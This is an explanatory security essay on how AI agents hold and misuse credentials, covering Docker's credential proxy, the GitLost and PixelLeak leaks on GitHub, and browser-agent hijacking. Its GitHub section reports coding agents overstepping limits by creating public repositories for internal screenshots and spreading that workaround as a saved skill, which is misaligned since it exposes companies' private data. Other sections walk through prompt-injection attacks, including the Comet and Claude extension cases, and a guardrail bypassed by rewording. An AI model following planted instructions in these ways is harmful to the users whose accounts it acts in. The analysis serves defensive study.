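Anthropic receives a normal request with a valid key, and the agent gets its answer without holding the key. These requests are encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each one, change its header and encrypt it again. The proxy can therefore read everything the agent sends to these services.

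Zenity's researchers got an AgentCore agent to send them its credentials by asking in a chat. The same request to Ben's agent would return only the placeholder "proxy-managed", and malicious code in a package would find the same string. If the agent sends the placeholder to an address that isn't on the list, the proxy doesn't replace it with the real credential, so the server receives only the placeholder.

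All of this depends on step 4. The proxy sends the real key wherever its rules allow, so anyone who can change those rules can obtain the key without access to the sandbox.

Docker's design also has exceptions that let real tokens into the sandbox. A kit, a packaged configuration for an agent, can switch off the placeholder for services that use an OAuth login, and Docker warns that this weakens the isolation. The proxy also can't manage OAuth logins for third-party agents, so if Ben logs in to a service inside one of their sandboxes, the token stays there. He would do better to store an API key, if the service offers one.

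### Who decides where a key may go

A kit specifies which agent Docker should run, what to install and which services the agent will need. It also specifies the address and header for each credential. Ben supplies only the key. This is reasonable for the agents that come with the product, because Docker wrote those kits and Ben already trusts Docker to run the proxy. But with a third-party kit, a stranger decides where the proxy sends Ben's key.

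Other arrangements let the key's owner make that decision. With Docker's experimental custom secrets, Ben names the permitted addresses when he stores the secret. In its cloud version, too, Docker substitutes the real value only in requests to hosts that the user has configured. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers a proxy on the same principle. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* describes a program outside the sandbox that adds credentials to matching requests, using secrets from the customer's workspace or the proxy's own settings. The customer can also use the proxy to control which destinations the sandbox may reach.

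Having the owner write the rule is safer, but Ben may not know which addresses a service uses. Docker's list has six for GitHub alone. If he gets tired of finding them one by one, he can use a wildcard that covers every address under a domain, but it has the same drawback as the wildcards in AgentCore's default role.

Custom secrets carry another risk because the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in the request, including the body, whereas for ordinary services it writes the key only into the header. Some services need this, but the key could end up in text that the service stores and later displays. Docker recommends the ordinary method wherever it works.

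Neither method limits by default which sandboxes can use a key. Unless Ben restricts it, a secret he stores is available to all his sandboxes, including one he opened briefly to try out a stranger's kit. Docker's cloud version likewise includes all of a user's custom secrets in each sandbox created from its launcher. Although the keys stay outside the sandbox, everything inside it has ambient authority to use them. Ben can restrict a secret to one named sandbox, and he probably should for a GitHub token.

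### An approval without an address check

Docker recognized the danger in third-party kits and added a consent step in version 0.43.0, according to *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026). The first time Ben runs a third-party kit that wants his Anthropic key, Docker shows him the address the kit has declared and asks for his approval. If he approves, Docker records the service's name and the approved address in a file on his laptop. When nobody is present to answer, as in an automated job, the sandbox starts without the credential.

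The flaw affected later runs. Suppose Ben approves a code-review kit that names Anthropic's own address as the destination for his Anthropic key. A month later, the kit's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, changes one line of its configuration to send the key to a server they control. When Ben starts the sandbox again, the software looks for an approval for "anthropic" and finds the one he already gave. The request's destination also matches the kit's rule, because the same person chose both. The proxy then adds the real key to the request and sends it to the attacker.

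Ben's file contained the approved address, but Faisal reports that the software never compared it with the request's destination. According to Docker's documentation, a kit that requests addresses outside an existing approval triggers a new prompt, but in the affected versions Ben would have seen none. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy was a confused deputy. It had authority to use Ben's key, but a file written by somebody else determined where it used the key.

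Ben also might not know that the kit had changed. A kit can come from a Git repository, a shared store of code and its history, and Docker loads the newest version from the repository's main branch unless the user names a particular revision. Naming a branch or tag gives only partial protection because the kit's author can point either one to different code. Naming a commit, which identifies one exact state of the files, would have kept the malicious line out until Ben chose to update. Docker introduced signatures for kits in August 2026, but a signature identifies a kit's publisher, who in this case could be the attacker.

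The flaw affected all thirteen services with built-in support, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Endor Labs rated its severity 8.2 out of 10. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. A thief can use a stolen Anthropic or OpenAI key to run up the owner's bill. A stolen GitHub token could expose a company's source code, depending on the token's permissions.

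### What an approval has to cover

Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, the new version restricts kits to the addresses the developer approved, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth logins. An approval with no address now counts as no approval. According to Docker's release notes, Docker had made a similar correction on 3 November, when version 0.51.0 stopped supplying custom secrets with no destination attached.

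Checking the address closes the route that Kennedy found. But the original approval had a second gap, because it applied to the service name rather than the kit that had asked. If Ben approved his Anthropic key for a kit he had read carefully, the approval also covered a kit he had never looked at. The table shows how a proxy would treat later changes, depending on what an approval covers. "Refuses" means the proxy withholds the key until Ben approves again.

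| What the approval covers | Same kit, new address | Different kit, approved address | Same kit, approved address, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Adds the key | Adds the key | Adds the key |
| Service and address | Refuses | Adds the key | Adds the key |
| Service, address and kit | Refuses | Refuses | Adds the key |
| Service, address and exact contents of the kit | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

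The affected versions behaved like the first row, and the fix IT之家 describes corresponds to the second. With that fix, an unfamiliar kit can no longer steal Ben's key, but if approvals still carry over between kits, it can spend his money at Anthropic or act on his GitHub account without asking him.

An approval should therefore name the credential, the destination and the requester, and the proxy should check all three on every request. Omitting the destination allows theft, and omitting the requester lets one program use another's permission. OAuth's designers faced the same problem with ordinary applications. An OAuth service normally issues a token to one registered program and sends the user back only to addresses that program registered beforehand.

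It is harder to decide whether the requester should mean the kit or one exact version of it. The last row of the table is the safest, but Ben would get a prompt after every spelling correction in the kit and would soon approve the prompts without reading them. It would be better to ask again only when an update changes the lines about credentials or network access, and to show him those lines. In the attack that Kennedy described, Ben would have seen an unfamiliar address next to the name of his Anthropic key. For now, according to Faisal, Endor Labs advises reviewing a kit before running it again if the reference to it can change.

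### An allowed connection in the log

Ben would have had trouble discovering the theft afterwards. IT之家 reports that the sandbox's policy log showed only that it had allowed a connection, not that the proxy had added a key to the request. Agents contact many addresses in ordinary work, so an unfamiliar one in the log might not have stood out. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) also notes that the missing detail made the activity look legitimate.

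Anthropic's records would also not have shown whether a request came from the thief or from Ben's agent, since both would have used Ben's key. The only signs of the thief would have been an unfamiliar network address or a sudden rise in spending.

A credential proxy handles every request that uses a key, so it can record which credential it added, for which sandbox and kit, and where the request went. If Docker's log had included those details, a search for requests that sent Ben's Anthropic key to an address outside Anthropic would have revealed the theft at once. Docker's other customers could also have used the log to find out whether they needed to replace their keys. Without those details, it was prudent for anyone who had run a third-party kit in an affected version to replace all their keys.

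### Using a key without reading it

Hiding a key from an agent does not limit what the agent can do with it. If text in a project file leads Ben's agent to try to delete a repository, the agent sends the request with a placeholder to GitHub, a destination Ben approved. The proxy supplies the real GitHub token, and GitHub deletes the repository. SSH keys have the same weakness. As Docker explains, programs in the sandbox can't read or copy Ben's SSH key, but they can use a helper on his laptop to sign with it, which is all they need to log in somewhere as Ben.

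The proxy still reduces the damage. An attacker who controls the agent can use the key only through that agent, and loses access when Ben shuts down the sandbox. If the attacker could copy the key, they could sell it or use it from anywhere until Ben cancelled it. Ben can also replace the key without changing the sandbox's files.

Network rules in Docker Sandboxes let the proxy filter requests by the path in the web address as well as the destination, so Ben's company could allow requests about one repository and block the rest. Such rules take effort to write and are easy to get wrong. In November 2026 Docker changed how they treat capital letters and told customers to review any rule that depended on capitalization. Restricting the token itself is more dependable because the service then enforces the limit. Docker's instructions for GitHub make this easy to overlook. They suggest reusing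 the token from the developer's GitHub command-line program, which may reach far more repositories than the agent needs.

A correct destination also doesn't guarantee that data goes to the right account. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published flaws in the product, includes one from October 2026 in which code in the sandbox could send its own credential alongside the one the proxy added. The proxy removed extra credentials only if it recognised them as placeholders. Some services could then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account, and whatever the agent had put in the request would end up there. That could include Ben's source code, although his key would be safe. The proxy should have removed every credential it had not supplied.

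Data can also leave the sandbox without any credential. Until a fix in June 2026, Docker applied its list of permitted destinations to web traffic but not to DNS lookups, the same gap BeyondTrust had found in AgentCore's Code Interpreter. A credential proxy protects keys but not the files the agent can read, which need separate protection.

### The proxy as a target

The other serious objection is that the proxy's operator holds a collection of keys worth stealing. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat product owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of many of Drift's customers. The tokens worked for whoever held them, so the attackers didn't have to break into Salesforce or any customer's network. According to Docker's *17,600 Actions*, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of Hugging Face,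 a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, and the exposed data included a single secret containing 136 keys.

This counts less against a credential proxy on Ben's laptop than against a hosted one. The local proxy uses keys that Ben would have kept on the laptop anyway, so an attacker who takes over the laptop gets them with or without Docker, and gets only Ben's. A hosted proxy may hold keys for thousands of customers, so one break-in could expose them all. Docker's cloud version never shows a saved secret again, and LangChain accepts credentials that users can write but not read back. These measures help if someone takes over a customer's account, but not if someone takes over the proxy, which has to be able to read a key to use it.

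Local proxies have had flaws too. When a user completes an OAuth login, the service returns tokens, which Docker's proxy was supposed to replace with placeholders before they reached the sandbox. A flaw from October 2026 allowed code in the sandbox to receive the real tokens, because the part that decided when to replace them treated addresses as case-sensitive and the part that routed requests did not. Kennedy had also found a flaw in the command that copies files between the laptop and the sandbox. Faisal reports that it could let a sandboxed agent read SSH keys and cloud credentials from the laptop's disk without involving the proxy. Docker finished fixing this flaw on 3 November.

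Despite these faults, a proxy is a better place for a key than the sandbox. The proxy runs a fixed set of code that engineers can review, while a coding agent's sandbox runs whatever the agent installs or writes. Docker could correct the proxy for everyone with one update, but a key left next to unreviewed code would be unsafe whatever Docker changed. The case for a hosted proxy is weaker, and customers who use one should give it short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. Docker's local version can fetch a credential from a password manager or another program when a request needs it, and by default caches it for 55 minutes. This reduces the number of long-lived keys in Docker's own store, but each key remains valid until it expires or the service that issued it revokes it.

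## GitHub: agents with accounts that reach too far

A credential proxy keeps Ben's GitHub token out of the sandbox, but GitHub still carries out every request the token allows. Some repositories are private, but anyone on the internet can read a public one. On many public repositories, anyone can also open an issue to ask a question or report a problem. People propose code changes in pull requests, which colleagues review.

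In 2026, two security companies described agents that copied private material to public pages on GitHub. In GitLost, an outsider could cause this by asking the agent a question. In PixelLeak, which involved no attacker, developers asked their agents for screenshots, and the agents published them because they found no other way to show them to reviewers.

### How GitHub identifies an agent

An agent on a developer's laptop can act under the developer's account. It uses either a login saved on the laptop or a personal access token, which the developer creates so that programs can act in their name. This is impersonation, as when Ana's agent used her login, because GitHub identifies only the developer. The developer can limit a "fine-grained" token to particular repositories and operations, or choose "All repositories". Haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* points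 out that personal access tokens can also let an agent create new public repositories.

An organisation can instead set up a GitHub App, which has its own identity. In its guide to tokens for automated workflows, GitHub recommends apps for production use. The workflow software gets an app token when a job starts and revokes it when the job ends, even if the job fails. The token covers only the current repository unless the workflow's author lists others. GitHub's logs show the app's name but not whom it was acting for.

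GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs when something happens in a repository, provides the narrowest credential. Each run gets a temporary token that works only in that repository, and whoever writes the job can restrict it further, for example to reading files. The token can't open the organisation's other private repositories, so anyone who wants an agent to read those must supply a personal or app token.

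### A public issue and a private file

GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows in February 2026. These workflows run an agent inside GitHub Actions, where it can work unattended. The workflow's author writes the agent's instructions in ordinary language and lists at the top of the file which events start a run, what permissions the agent has and which actions it may take.

Sasi Levi, research lead at the security company Noma, tested a workflow that answered questions in a public repository. Levi reports in *GitLost* (6 July 2026) that when someone assigned an issue to a person, the agent read the issue and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

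The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine note from a sales executive. One of its questions was about a file in a private repository. The agent looked up the file and posted its contents in the public reply. In Noma's test the file held only a title and a short description, but the agent could have published anything else its credential let it read.

An attacker would have needed no access to the organisation and no programming skill. The agent was a confused deputy, because it used its own permission to read the file for someone who wasn't allowed to read it. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the fault as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. Noma's agent could read private repositories while taking questions from the public.

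### The token behind the access

MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's settings, which limited the run's own token to reading the repository where the workflow ran, so that token could not have opened the private repository. The agent must therefore have had another credential. Several developers who commented on Noma's test issue said it was a personal access token that the researchers had created and given access to private repositories.

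The settings didn't mention this token. According to GitHub's documentation, if a customer stores a personal token under a reserved name, the workflow software will use it for the agent's GitHub tools even if the workflow file doesn't mention it. Noma's token probably reached the agent this way. A colleague reviewing the file would have seen nothing beyond read-only access to one repository. With an app token, the author would have had to list the private repository in the settings, where a reviewer could see it.

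A separate setting limits which repositories the agent's GitHub tools can open. The author can restrict the tools to the current repository, to public repositories or to repositories on a list. Without this setting, the tools can open every repository the token covers.

### What GitHub's protections checked

GitHub had foreseen such leaks. Its March description of the product's security, *Under the hood* (2026), warns that a manipulated agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. MCP Directory reports that the product's several layers of protection were active during Noma's test.

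The agent's GitHub token was read-only, so the agent couldn't alter the private repository. The leak still worked because the agent only had to read a file and propose a comment.

The agent also ran in a container, and a gateway outside the container held the GitHub token, much as Docker's proxy does. The agent didn't need to steal the token, because the gateway fetched the file for it.

A firewall restricted the internet addresses the agent could contact, but the text was sent out in a GitHub comment. The workflow had to be able to post comments to answer anyone.

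GitHub can also stop the agent from reading content written by people who aren't trusted in the repository. According to its documentation, it does this automatically in public repositories. This filter might have been the most useful protection here, since an agent can't follow instructions it never sees. But Noma used its own repositories, and if the researchers wrote the issue from an account with rights there, the filter would not have hidden it. The demonstration leaves some doubt about whether a stranger's issue would have reached the agent, although Levi presents the attack as open to anyone.

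A further layer checks the agent's output before anything becomes public. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent can only read, and it submits each intended action to a separate job to carry out. In Noma's workflow, the agent proposed a comment, the only kind of action allowed, and the job had no rule against including text from a private repository.

The gateway did have a way to make such a rule, because it can label data by the private repository it came from, and an output can reject data with the wrong label. But GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg*, the gateway's own documentation, shows that the software chose the acceptable labels based on what the agent had permission to read. If the agent could read all repositories, the output accepted everything. If the author had limited the agent to three private repositories, the output accepted data from those three. In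 both cases, the output accepted the data even if the comment would be public.

Finally, a threat-detection job examined the output. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. A project description contains no password and looks like a helpful answer. Levi reports that GitHub's guardrails should have prevented the leak, but that adding one ordinary word to the request led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing. MCP Directory takes this to mean that the word made the threat-detection job miss the leak, but Levi's account fits a change in the agent's own behaviour at least as well. Either way, the protection depended on how a model interpreted a sentence, which an attacker can keep rewording until it works.

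None of these layers checked whether the agent should have had the token. GitHub acknowledges in its description of the product's architecture that one of the layers does not protect against permissions that someone assigned wrongly when creating a credential.

### Whose fault was it?

Several developers told Noma on the issue page that it had created the problem itself. The researchers had made a token with broad access and given it to an agent that answered the public, although GitHub's instructions advise limiting access to the repositories a workflow needs. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also calls the agent misconfigured. MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to set up the condition it tests, and that the number of real organisations that have done the same is what matters. It suspects some have, but gives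 no count.

The developers are right that a customer makes a serious mistake by giving a public-facing agent access to private repositories, and GitHub can't know which grants are mistakes. But GitHub chose to have its software pick up a stored token even when the workflow file doesn't mention it, and to have the repository setting default to everything the token covers. These choices make the mistake easy to commit and hard for a reviewer to notice.

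MCP Directory also quotes a Hacker News user who proposed giving such an agent only permissions that its user also has. This is close to the rule that David C relayed from Willison and Bista. The restriction would hamper a personal assistant, but it would do little harm to an agent that answers strangers in public, because strangers have no right to the private files.

### GitHub's response

According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning customers about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added one when The Next Web wrote about the case. Later in July, Callahan (2026) reported in *GitLost* that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the risky configuration but had not issued a security advisory or a public statement.

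GitHub's code shows a more substantial change. On 12 July, six days after Noma's publication, GitHub merged *feat* (2026), an update that lets customers opt out of a block on moving data from private repositories to public places. Customers now have to request such transfers, and the software's strict mode rejects a blanket exemption. The timing may be a coincidence, since the update doesn't mention GitLost and the specification behind it already contained the block. Still, Noma's test lacked this rule. The block is based on where the text came from and who will be able to read it, and doesn't depend on a model noticing a suspicious request.

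GitHub had also received an earlier warning in May 2025, when Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs showed that an issue in a public repository could lead a user's agent to reveal private information. The agent used GitHub's own server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to outside tools. It could read private data, was exposed to a stranger's instructions and could send information out, a combination that Willison called a "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) advised users to limit their agents to the repositories they needed.

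That August, GitHub added secret scanning to the MCP server. GitHub (2025) warned that the scanning would not stop leaks of other data, and again recommended least-privilege tokens. GitHub Agentic Workflows gave agents access to repositories through the same MCP server, so the weakness that Invariant Labs had found in a user's own assistant reappeared in an unattended job.

### PixelLeak: screenshots with nowhere to go

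When developers change how a program looks, reviewers often want before-and-after screenshots. Developers can upload images to a pull request on GitHub's website. Agents mostly work from the command line, and GitHub's command-line program had no way to attach images until September 2026.

Images stored in a private repository would appear broken in the pull request. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) describes agents that tried a private repository in the developer's personal account, then switched to a public one when that failed or the reviewers couldn't see the images. The images then displayed in the pull request, but anyone who found the repository could see them too.

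*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations, or 343 according to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*. Glow thinks others are probably affected. Mynavi News notes that Glow hasn't explained how it found and counted the images, or said whether outsiders downloaded any.

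Some of the images exposed sensitive business data as well as unfinished software. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots containing a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, the images included an internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

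In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. A company can control the repositories in its own GitHub organisation, but not those in an employee's personal account. The manufacturer's security team hadn't noticed the billing records, which were still public when Glow got in touch. Glow therefore tells companies to start their search with the people who contribute to their private repositories, including those who have left. It also warns that ordinary scanners read text and would miss a customer's details in a picture.

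The developers' accounts had every permission these uploads required. GitHub lets people create public repositories because many of them want to publish their own code. An agent acting under a developer's account can do the same during a company task, even though the company hasn't authorized it to publish anything.

### How the workaround spread

About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow says that at several large companies, the agent found the program and started using it. At one payments company, four employees each had their own gitshot repository.

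Agents at a software vendor passed the method on. In early July, agents working for several engineers began to publish screenshots. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, and they then used it for every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings of the company's product, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

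Like the false memories that Zenity planted in AgentCore agents, a saved skill affects later work unrelated to the original request. But the vendor's own agents wrote this skill, so a search for an intruder would have found nothing. An agent that loads the skill treats publication as the normal procedure from the start, without having to run into the missing upload feature or consider alternatives.

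Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory with Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5 model. The researchers asked for a new header colour in a private version of Minesweeper, along with images of the result. The agent reasoned that reviewers couldn't see images stored in a private repository and that it had to keep extra files out of the project. It concluded, "so I created a new public repo". It had identified the project as private, but its reasoning covered only how to display the pictures and where to store them. The test confirms that an agent can make this choice on an innocent task with no hostile text, though a single test can't show how often agents do so.

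GitHub removed the original obstacle on 1 September, eight days before Glow began to notify companies. Version 2.99.0 of its command-line program can attach files to pull requests, issues and comments, and GitHub says coding agents can use this feature. The feature requires write access to the repository and doesn't work with GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. An agent with an old skill may keep publishing screenshots until someone deletes the skill.

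Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* quotes Glow's advice that security teams should configure agents centrally so that they don't work unattended. A developer who saw a request to create a public repository might well have refused it, but it is safer if the agent's identity lacks permission to create one.

### One public and 40 private repositories

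Suppose Ana and Ben's company has one public GitHub repository, which contains code that customers use, and 40 private ones. An agent answers customers' issues in the public repository. Months ago, Ben stored a personal token in the public repository that covers all 41, so that a different workflow could copy tasks to a private planning repository. GitHub's token guide lists this kind of stored token among those that an agent's GitHub tools use automatically. The agent can therefore read all 40 private repositories, though nobody intended it to and the run's own token would not let it read any of them.

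The company might want the agent to consult one private repository, which holds a list of known faults. A token for that repository and the public one would reduce the number of private repositories at risk from 40 to 1. To protect the last one, the company also needs a rule about where the data may go. For instance, once the agent has read the list of faults, its reply could wait for an employee's approval. Honest customers would then wait longer too. (Designs that track data in this way are a form of information-flow control, which a later section covers.)

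Meanwhile, Ben asks the agent on his laptop to correct a billing screen in one private repository and show the reviewers a screenshot. The agent uses his account and can read 41 repositories. Limiting it to the one it is working on would not prevent the leak, because the screenshot comes from that repository. The table shows what each change would do if the company made no other changes and the answering agent didn't need the list of faults.

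| Change | Private repositories open to a stranger's question | Ben's screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Public |
| Each agent can read only the repository it works in | 0 | Public |
| GitHub's workflow software blocks private data from public places | 0 | Public |
| No agent can create repositories outside the company's organisation | 40 | Not in a new public repository |

The block in the workflow software doesn't help Ben, because his agent runs on his laptop, outside that software. The ban on new repositories doesn't stop the answering agent from leaking private files through a comment in an existing repository.

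To apply the ban to Ben's agent, the company could give it an app token for the one private repository and run it in a sandbox without Ben's saved login. Without the sandbox, the agent could find the login and go back to using his account. Haulos warns that app tokens don't restrict access to existing public repositories, so the agent might be able to put data there instead. It could also upload data to an image-hosting website unless the sandbox's network rules blocked the site. But since September, an agent with write access to the private repository has been able to attach the screenshot to the pull request, so it no longer needs to put it elsewhere.

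## Browser agents: acting inside a user's logged-in sessions

Ben's coding agent could publish his screenshot because it used his GitHub account. A browser may hold logins for dozens of sites, and an agent that controls the browser can use all of them. It reads web pages, then clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. Some browser agents are built into a browser, such as Gemini in Google's Chrome or the assistant in Perplexity's Comet. Others are extensions, add-on programs that users install. Anthropic's extension for Chrome left beta in August 2026 and is open to all paying subscribers, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

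### How a browser tells sites apart

When Ana logs in to her company's mail site, the site gives her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and attaches to later requests to that site. The cookie works like a bearer token, so the site treats any request that carries it as Ana's, whether it came from her click, a script on the page, or an agent. This makes the cookie a form of ambient authority. Sites can tell the browser to leave the cookie off requests that begin on another site, but an agent gets around this by opening the mail site in a tab, as Ana would.

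Ana may have her bank open in one tab and an unfamiliar forum in another. The forum's scripts run in the same browser that holds the bank's cookie. To keep the pages apart, the browser gives each one an origin, and two pages share an origin only if their scheme (usually https), host name and port all match. The same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, stops a script from one origin from reading another origin's content. The forum's script may be able to send a request to the bank, but it can't read the reply. The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as a news site does with an advertisement.

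A site can display content it doesn't trust, such as a web page that a stranger sent as an attachment, in a sandboxed frame. By default, the browser gives the frame an opaque origin, a label that matches no other origin, not even that of the site that supplied the content. Scripts in the frame therefore can't read the site's cookies or stored data. Servers see the origin of a request from such a frame as "null", which is the same for all opaque origins. Browsers generally treat files opened from the user's disk the same way, so a downloaded page can't read the file next to it.

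Extensions have a separate kind of identity, an ID made of a fixed string of letters. When one extension sends a message to another, the browser attaches the sender's ID. But extensions can also run scripts inside websites' pages, and if a script runs as part of the page itself, the browser gives its messages the page's origin.

### Reading one site and acting on another

Suppose Ana asks a browser agent to find a delivery date on a supplier's website and add it to her calendar. Because the agent works through her tabs with her cookies, it can write to her calendar, which the supplier's scripts cannot do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that these products are meant to read one site and act on another, whereas the same-origin policy relies on a person to decide what passes between sites. Ana's agent makes that decision using a model that has just read the supplier's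 text, so instructions planted in that text can affect any site where she is logged in.

In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that invisible text in a Reddit discussion could hijack Perplexity's Comet. When a user asked Comet to summarise the discussion, the text could lead the agent to open Gmail in another tab, find the user's email address and take actions the user hadn't asked for. Perplexity tried to fix the flaw, but Brave later found that it hadn't fixed it, according to *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The attack didn't violate the same-origin policy, because no script from Reddit accessed Gmail. Instead, Comet acted as a confused deputy, using its own access to the user's Gmail to follow the instruction from Reddit.

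Other browsers shared Comet's problem. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with agents and found wide differences in what the agents could read and do. ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all left ways around the same-origin policy. Homeland Security News Wire's *Some Agentic AI Browsers Come with Major Cybersecurity Risks* reports that the researchers successfully attacked Atlas, using a website to steal information from another site framed within it. They found the conditions for a similar attack in the other three but didn't complete one. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

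The attack on Atlas shows that an agent can cross the boundary without opening a new tab. A browser keeps a page separate from the frames inside it, but an agent that reads the whole tab receives their contents together. If the agent then types text from a frame into the outer page, that page's scripts can read it too.

Vendors have since trained their models to resist planted text, with only partial success. In August 2026, a year after Brave's finding, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on agents in Claude, Comet, Atlas, Microsoft Edge and Gemini in Chrome. CTech reports that some of the attacks needed no click from the user.

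### The Claude extension: the right page, the wrong script

Anthropic's extension has a side panel where the user types instructions. Anthropic also wanted its website, claude.ai, to be able to start tasks in the panel, such as practice exercises for new users. So the extension accepted messages from the website and had to check which ones were genuine.

Anthropic's browser extension at first accepted messages from any subdomain of claude.ai. Koi, a security company, found a faulty component on one subdomain that let any website send the extension a prompt without the user seeing it. Koi reported this on 26 December 2025, and on 15 January 2026 Anthropic changed the extension to accept messages only from the exact origin `https://claude.ai`.

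That origin still covered too many senders. On 27 April, the browser security company LayerX reported to Anthropic that another extension could run a script in the claude.ai page and use it to give Claude any instruction. Its researchers built an extension that had Claude share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copy code from a private GitHub repository, and send a summary of the user's last five emails to an outside address, then delete the sent message.

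The browser correctly identified the messages as coming from a script running in claude.ai, but it didn't identify whose script it was. Anthropic's scripts and those of any extension with access to the page all run there under the same origin. If the rogue extension had sent its message directly to Claude's extension, the browser would have attached the rogue extension's ID, and Claude's extension could have refused the message. Because the message went through the page, the browser attached Anthropic's origin instead.

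The attack requires an extension that can run a script on claude.ai. LayerX says the extension needs no permissions, but this is true only in the sense that it requests none of Chrome's special permissions. The Hacker News (2026) therefore tells users to review any extension that can read or change data on claude.ai. Such an extension could already read the user's conversations with Claude. The flaw also let it use Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub through Claude's access to them.

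Anthropic replied the next day that LayerX's report was a duplicate of an earlier one, and that an upcoming release would remove the part of the extension that received the messages. The release of 6 May kept that part but added approval requests in the side panel, which other extensions can't click. LayerX found that these requests didn't appear if the user had chosen the "Act without asking" mode, and that an attacker could open a second panel that behaved as though the user had chosen that mode. Anthropic didn't respond to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack victims'*.

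Anthropic also stopped accepting free text from the page and limited the page to requesting nine fixed tasks. Three of these tasks read the user's mail, latest Google document and calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' objection that this restricted the possible requests without restricting who could make them.

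A task now started when the user clicked a button on the page. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Manifold Security found that the extension never checked the mark, so another extension could forge the click. By default the user still had to approve the task, which made this much less serious than the original flaw, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran at once. Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying fault under LayerX's finding, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". In July, The Hacker News examined the latest version, eight releases later, and found the code unchanged.

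LayerX recommends that the page sign its requests, that the extension accept messages from named extensions instead of from an origin, and that each approval cover one action, once. Signing would add limited protection, because a script running in the page can often use the page's signing key. Removing the channel between the page and the extension, as Anthropic initially said it would, would be more reliable. Users would then have to start every task in the side panel, and new users would lose a convenient introduction.

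Google had made a related mistake in Chrome. The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026) describes how an ordinary extension could insert a script into the panel where Gemini runs. The script then had the panel's privileges, including access to local files, the camera and the microphone. Gal Weizman, then at Unit 42, reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google patched it in early January.

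Weizman later joined Forever Security and found a similar fault in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude on a desktop computer. An extension that controlled the claude.ai page could make the desktop agent run commands, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman argues that a logged-in session is "not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command". Ana's cookie proves that she logged in at some point, but Dispatch treated it as her consent to everything that followed. Anthropic accepted the report and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October 2026, but Weizman says that other Claude features rely on the same assumption.

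### Browsers inside coding assistants

Many coding assistants now have a built-in browser that the agent uses to preview web pages it is building or to read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Forever published a study of five of these browsers. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* lists three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Each vendor had loosened its browser's restrictions to make the agent more useful, and each product failed to enforce one of the three rules.

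| Assistant | Rule that gave way | Position on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Pages can't run commands | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Local files can't read other files | Not among the open flaws; Anthropic had declined Forever's report |
| VS Code | Local files can't read other files | Open; Microsoft had declined the report |
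| Codex | Local files can't read other files | Open; OpenAI had not replied |

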